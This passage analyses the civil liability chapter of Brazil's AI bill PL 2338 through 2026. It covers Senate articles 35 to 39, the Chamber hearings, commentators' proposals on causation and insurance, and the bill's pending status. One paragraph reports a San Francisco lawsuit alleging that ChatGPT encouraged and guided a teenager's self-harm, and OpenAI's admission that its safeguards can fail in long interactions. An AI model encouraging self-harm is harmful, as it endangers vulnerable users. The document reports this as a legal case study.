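The liability chapter of the Senate text runs from article 35 to article 39. Articles 38 and 39 keep companies liable for harm they cause in supervised test programmes and preserve liability rules in special laws. Many summaries still present article 27 of the 2023 bill as the current rule, and the article number is the quickest way to spot them.

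### How the cases come out

The patient whose tumour the clinic's tool missed is a consumer, so article 35 puts her claim under the Consumer Defense Code. She can claim the full R$100,000 from either the clinic or the supplier if the court treats both as suppliers of the service. The companies can still win by proving that there was no defect, and she can no longer cite article 27 in reply. But article 37 could require them to disprove causation if she cannot realistically investigate the tool. A self-employed doctor who used it would be liable only for fault, since the bill no longer contains a strict liability rule that conflicts with the code's exception for professionals.

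Outside consumer law, the results are less predictable. The job applicant rejected by a screening tool could have relied on strict liability under the 2023 bill. Now she has to convince a judge that automated screening is a risky activity under the Civil Code, although a high-risk classification would help her. The bill no longer limits her to collecting each company's share separately, but the general rules on joint liability determine whether she can collect the full amount from one company.

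The furniture maker with the mistranslated catalogue no longer benefits from an automatic presumption of fault. It would normally have to prove carelessness, though the judge could reverse the burden of proof. The contractor injured by an industrial robot is probably better off, because he can rely on the Civil Code's risk clause without first arguing that it still applies despite article 27.

Business therefore got only part of what CIPL had asked for. The Senate text removed the automatic link between high risk and strict liability, as well as the presumption against suppliers of low-risk tools. But it doesn't guarantee that careful operators will be liable only for negligence, and it drops the rule limiting each company's liability to its own share. Idec didn't get the universal strict liability it wanted either, although courts could still adopt its reading of the risk clause.

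### Mulholland's criticism

Mulholland calls the change a setback. In 2022 she opposed having a liability chapter at all. She now argues that referring to the codes merely states the obvious and leaves judges to develop standards case by case, with inconsistent results. She accepts that special legislation isn't always better than general law, but thinks AI raises problems of causation and shared responsibility that the codes were not designed to solve.

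Mulholland also believes that the two tiers encouraged prevention, because companies had to assess and document risks to avoid or reduce their liability. This is true of presumed fault, where a company can win the case with good records, but less true of strict liability, where it pays regardless of its records. Strict liability still encourages prevention by making accidents expensive. Mulholland contrasts the Senate's choice with the EU's AI Act, which classifies systems by risk. The comparison doesn't help much here, because that act does not explicitly cover liability, as CIPL noted, and the Senate kept risk categories for regulatory duties.

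Her criticism of article 37 is more convincing. The article does not define when proof becomes "excessively onerous", so victims who can afford technical experts may be better able to show that they need the reversal.

Mulholland illustrates the problem with a decision of the São Paulo Court of Justice from 31 October 2024, weeks before the Senate vote. A professional voice actor claimed that an advertisement made with a Microsoft tool had used his voice without permission. The trial judge dismissed the claim, reasoning that the voice was AI-generated. The appeal court annulled the judgment and ordered an expert comparison of the voices, holding that using a commercial AI tool did not remove the advertiser's duty of care. Mulholland thinks the court had to improvise because it lacked a special rule. But the case shows that general law could apply to a company that used AI, and that the court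 could correct a poor first decision without waiting for Congress.

Mulholland argues that the change serves, at least implicitly, economic interests opposed to stricter liability. The lobbying makes this plausible, but it doesn't establish why the Senate made this change. Gomes could have reached a similar result by following the advice that Mulholland and the other three specialists gave in 2022.

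### Alves in 2024

Alves remained close to the bill during the year. At a Senate debate on 11 June, Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, a member of the National Council of Justice, noticed him in the chamber and said he was part of a group revising the rules on AI in the courts. Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024) does not list Alves among the day's 14 invited speakers.

On 28 November Gomes thanked several members of the Commission of Jurists for their help with the text as a whole, including "Fabrício de Mota", almost certainly Alves. This doesn't show that Alves worked on the liability chapter or agreed with it. A limited search found no comment by him on the removal of the two tiers. The new article 36 is in some tension with his 2023 warning about leaving courts too much room for interpretation, but he may have considered the existing codes definite enough.

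## The liability dispute in the Chamber of Deputies, 2025 and 2026

After the Senate vote, the bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in May 2025. The committee's rapporteur, Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro, writes the version deputies will vote on. The Chamber could keep the Senate's references to the two codes, bring back the commission's two tiers, or write a different rule.

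### The hearings of 2025

The committee held twelve public hearings between May and September 2025, one to settle its work plan and eleven with invited outside speakers. According to Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, 33.1% of these speakers came from companies, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society and 15% from the scientific and technical community. The study comes from Data Privacy Brasil, a research and teaching organisation that Bruno Bioni of the Commission of Jurists helps to direct, but does not give the organisation's own position.

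Liability was a minor subject. The hearings covered themes such as fundamental rights, governance, competitiveness, data centres and copyright, but none was devoted to compensation. Rodrigues and colleagues list choices that were still open at the end, including how to grade risk and whether to regulate general models or the systems built on them. They also record an analogy between an engine and a car, in which the model is presumably the engine. The analogy wouldn't necessarily protect a model's developer from consumers' claims, because the Consumer Defense Code already makes the manufacturer of a component that causes damage jointly and severally liable with the company that built it into the product.

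Some proposals from the hearing of 16 September would affect compensation indirectly. Renan Gaya of the Ministry of Management suggested making the preliminary risk assessment compulsory again, with a simplified official method ready within two years, according to the summary that the legislative consultants Carneiro and Fernandes wrote for the committee. Gaya was thinking of regulation, but the change would also give a judge applying article 36 a risk classification that predated the accident.

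Gaya also wanted systems used to decide access to essential services to count as high-risk only if they were highly autonomous and determined the outcome. Article 36 lists autonomy and risk as separate reasons for choosing a liability regime. Under Gaya's definition, a person wrongly refused a benefit by an official who relied on a low-autonomy tool would lose both arguments for strict liability.

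Alexandre Gonçalves de Amorim, president of the federal data-processing company Serpro, said that high-risk systems are those that need a human decision to guarantee people's rights, and that they imply greater responsibility if harm occurs. He did not specify whether "greater" meant strict liability. Marcos Ferrari of Conexis Brasil Digital, which represents telecommunications companies, asked the committee to exclude his whole sector from the law. The two codes would still apply to those companies, but people harmed by their systems could not use article 37 to reverse the burden of proof.

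Dora Kaufman and Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, objected to the term "AI agents". The bill uses it for the people and companies that develop, distribute or deploy a system, while the industry uses it for software that acts autonomously. Article 36 covers liability for damage from systems that "AI agents" operate or use, so a reader who took the industry's meaning would misunderstand who is responsible.

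### IBM's argument about control

Jonathan Goudinho, who manages government relations at IBM Brasil, asked the committee to divide responsibilities more clearly between developers and deployers, the companies that put a system to use. He gave the example of a large language model offered through a programming interface, which one company might use in retail and another for medical diagnosis, a high-risk use. He argued that the deployer controls the final risk.

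Alves was referring to article 25, which makes both developer and deployer responsible for assessing a system's impact. He feared that the developer of a general model would have to answer for an assessment that depended on the deployer's later choices. But he did not want to exempt developers, who would give deployers the information needed for the best possible assessment. One of his general principles was that the law should hold both responsible.

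Goudinho did not propose control by the deployer as a rule for compensation, and it would suit only some accidents. A clinic that uses a retail chatbot to diagnose patients against the developer's instructions has created the risk. If a model sold for medical use misreads scans because of a flaw in its training, however, the clinic chose the use but could not see or fix the flaw. A patient may be unable to tell these cases apart before she sues, and under joint and several liability she does not have to.

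Goudinho also recommended a "safe harbour" under which companies that follow recognised technical standards and international good practice would be presumed to comply with the AI law. This is narrower than the presumption CIPL had requested earlier, that companies following a code of good practice were not negligent. Compliance with the AI law wouldn't by itself defeat a claim based on strict liability.

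The presumption could matter a good deal in a fault case. Suppose a judge reverses the burden of proof under article 37 because the victim can't investigate the system. The company must then prove that it took care, and it produces evidence that it followed an international standard. If the presumption applies in civil courts, the victim may have to show why the standard was inadequate, the kind of technical argument that article 37 was meant to spare her. The Chamber could avoid this by limiting the presumption to proceedings before the regulator.

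Another of Goudinho's proposals might help both sides. He thought terms such as "potential harm" and "reversibility" were too vague for classifying systems, and suggested scales of severity or probability like those used in ordinary risk management. Since the Senate text uses risk as one factor in deciding which liability regime applies, clearer scales would also make compensation easier to predict.

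### FIEMG's case for the existing codes

FIEMG, the industry federation of Minas Gerais state, put its view of liability in *Privacidade em Pauta*, a guide to help companies understand the bill. Bernardo Grossi, who wrote the liability chapter, argues that the Civil Code already provides strict liability for risky activities and that a parallel regime could cause conflicting interpretations and great legal uncertainty. He thinks the concepts of risky activity and defect are flexible enough that Brazil may not need special liability rules for AI.

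Grossi also objects to the categories of "high risk" and "excessive risk", which he says are imported mainly from European regulation and do not connect with the Brazilian concepts of strict liability, fault and presumed fault. The commission did connect them in the 2023 bill by assigning a liability rule to each category. The objection is fairer as a criticism of the Senate text, which requires judges to consider risk without specifying how it affects liability.

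But it isn't always clear which version Grossi is criticising. The guide's introduction names the Senate text as its basis, and Grossi discusses articles 35 to 37 by their Senate numbers. He then says the risk classification determines whether strict liability, presumed fault or ordinary fault applies, which is close to the 2023 rule and is not in the Senate's articles. Another chapter of the guide still divides companies into suppliers and operators, as the 2023 bill did. His warning about a parallel regime therefore applies much more strongly to the commission's draft than to the text before the Chamber, which mostly does what he recommends.

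Grossi regrets that legislators did not use the bill to debate compulsory insurance, which he thinks could protect victims better and make costs more predictable for companies. Mulholland, who disagrees with him about the liability rule, had recommended compulsory insurance in 2022. In the case of the clinic and its bankrupt supplier, an insurer could pay the supplier's R$70,000, up to the limit of the policy. The law would still have to specify when a supplier is liable, and neither version of the bill requires insurance.

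He advises companies, whether or not the bill passes, to document how they train and validate systems, keep logs and old versions, and classify risks properly, so that they can show diligence. Even under strict liability, these records could help a company show that its system was not defective or did not cause the harm.

### Mulholland's proposal on causation

It is easier to tell which version of the bill Mulholland's 2026 article discusses, because she quotes the Senate text and compares it with the commission's draft. She criticises the removal of the two tiers and also argues that any special rule should deal with "algorithmic causation", the link between how a system works and the harm it produces.

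She wants courts to be able to presume this link. The victim would still have to prove damage, then show that the defendant's activity created a risk of that damage and that the damage is a typical consequence of the activity. The victim would not have to reconstruct what happened inside the system, and judges could use statistics to decide whether the link was probable enough.

One of Mulholland's examples is a credit system that systematically refuses loans to people of a particular ethnic origin. Some invented figures show how her approach might work. Among equally creditworthy applicants, the system refuses 30 of 100 from that group and 10 of 100 from everyone else. If bias accounts for the whole difference, about 20 of the 30 refusals would not have happened without it. A refused applicant from that group can't prove that she is one of the 20, but there is a two-in-three chance that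 she is.

A judge who asked only whether bias was the more likely cause would find for all 30 applicants, including the 10 whom an unbiased system would also have refused. If the system refused 15 applicants instead of 30, the chance that bias caused any given refusal would fall to one in three, and all 15 would lose, although the bias had harmed 5 of them. Awarding each applicant a share of her loss would avoid both results but undercompensate those the bias had harmed. Mulholland does not set a threshold, and a statute that adopted her presumption would need one, or at least a rule for such cases.

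Mulholland also discusses a lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide filed it in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged and guided their son's self-harm over months of conversation. OpenAI expressed regret and acknowledged that its safeguards can fail in long interactions. Mulholland asks how far a system that generates text by sampling from probabilities can cause an autonomous human act, and argues that traditional theories of causation assume a deterministic chain of events.

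The sampling seems less of an obstacle than she suggests, because a court can read the message a chatbot sent even if the system might have produced a different one. It is harder to determine how much the conversation contributed to a person's decision, but that problem also arises when the other party is human. The parents' claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The Consumer Defense Code also covers design defects and insufficient information about risks, so a Brazilian court would have legal categories to start from, even if causation remained difficult to establish.

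Mulholland's last proposal concerns harm to which several parties contributed, such as a model's developer, the company that trained it further and the company that deployed it. She credits the commission with recognising this problem when it made each company liable for its share. But joint and several liability would better fit her concern about victims who cannot afford complex litigation.

### Certainty or case-by-case choice

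Grossi and Mulholland both appeal to legal certainty, but Grossi fears two competing regimes, while Mulholland fears that judges will choose between fault and strict liability case by case. Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, whom Mulholland quotes as an opposing view, argued in 2019 that new technological questions don't necessarily need new legal solutions. They wrote that interpreters can usually find an answer in the values of the existing system, except where legislation is indispensable.

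The parties can tell from references to the codes which statute to consult. This settles much of the question of liability in consumer cases but much less outside consumer law, where a court must still decide whether using a particular AI system is a risky activity. The flexibility that Grossi values in the codes also leaves that decision to the judge.

But Mulholland overstates how much of this discretion comes from the bill. Judges would have to interpret the Civil Code's risk clause even if Congress passed nothing. Article 36 adds factors for them to consider, but it makes an exception where another law provides otherwise, so their effect is hard to predict.

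A company could argue that liability under the Civil Code requires fault unless the activity is risky, so the factors only help to identify risky activities. A victim could reply that the Civil Code also allows strict liability whenever a statute provides for it, and that article 36 is such a statute. The company's reading fits better with the opening of article 36, which keeps liability subject to the Civil Code, but a court might prefer the victim's reading because it gives the factors a larger role.

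Suppose two job applicants in different cities sue employers that used the same screening tool. One judge emphasises that recruitment is high-risk and applies strict liability. The other requires fault because a recruiter made the final choice, which left the tool with little autonomy. Article 36 gives some support to both decisions, and the difference could last until a higher court resolved it. Under the 2023 bill, strict liability would have applied in both cases.

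Restoring the two tiers now would not remove all the uncertainty. In the FIEMG guide's chapter on risk, Henrique Cunha Souza Lima explains that a listed use counts as high-risk under the Senate text only if the system really influences the decision. An employer facing automatic strict liability would have a strong reason to argue that its recruiter had ignored the tool. The judge would then decide the narrower question of whether the tool had really influenced the decision, so the outcome would still be more predictable.

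Both writers describe the reversal of the burden of proof in article 37 as something that a judge may order, but the article states that the judge "inverterá" (shall reverse) the burden. Brazil's data protection law uses the weaker "poderá inverter" (may reverse).

### Alves in 2025 and 2026

It is unclear whether Alves commented on the liability articles in 2025 or 2026. Rodrigues and colleagues removed speakers' names from the statements they analysed, so their study cannot show whether he contributed to the hearings. Mulholland and Grossi do not discuss his views. To conclude that he said nothing, one would have to search the recordings and full transcripts published by the Chamber, as well as his articles and interviews.

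There is therefore no later statement to compare with his speech of October 2023. Both sides of the Chamber dispute could draw on that speech. His warning about a dangerous margin of interpretation resembles Mulholland's complaint about article 36, and his emphasis on legal certainty resembles Grossi's complaint about parallel regimes. His preference for a detailed law is closer to Mulholland's position, though he did not apply it to compensation.

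### Where the bill stands in December 2026

In early June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, hoped that the special committee would vote by 9 June and the full Chamber by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). He said it was possible to combine freedom with "um tipo de responsabilização" (a type of accountability). "Responsabilização" can mean legal liability or accountability more broadly, so it is unclear from the remark which liability rule he favours.

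Motta soon ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, added that progress depended on talks with the Senate. An agreement would save time, because the bill has to return to the Senate if the Chamber amends it. In August Ribeiro had still not presented his opinion, and the vote had been delayed until after the October elections.

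The bill was still pending in the Chamber on 5 November, when Caldero wrote about its provisions on paying rights holders (*Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026). A limited search of news from October to early December found no report from Ribeiro, no new liability text and no vote. The Chamber did finish voting on a separate bill about competition in digital markets (Câmara dos Deputados, *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*).

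On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess due to begin on 23 December, with the 2027 budget among the main priorities. The same day the Chamber gave 16 bills urgent status, which lets them skip the subject committees and go to the floor. They include bills on taxing data-centre services and on police access to platform users' data (Grandi, 2026, *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*). The newly elected Chamber takes office on 1 February 2027. Unless the current deputies vote on PL 2338 before then, their successors will have to choose the liability rule. Meanwhile, courts will continue to decide AI cases under the existing codes.
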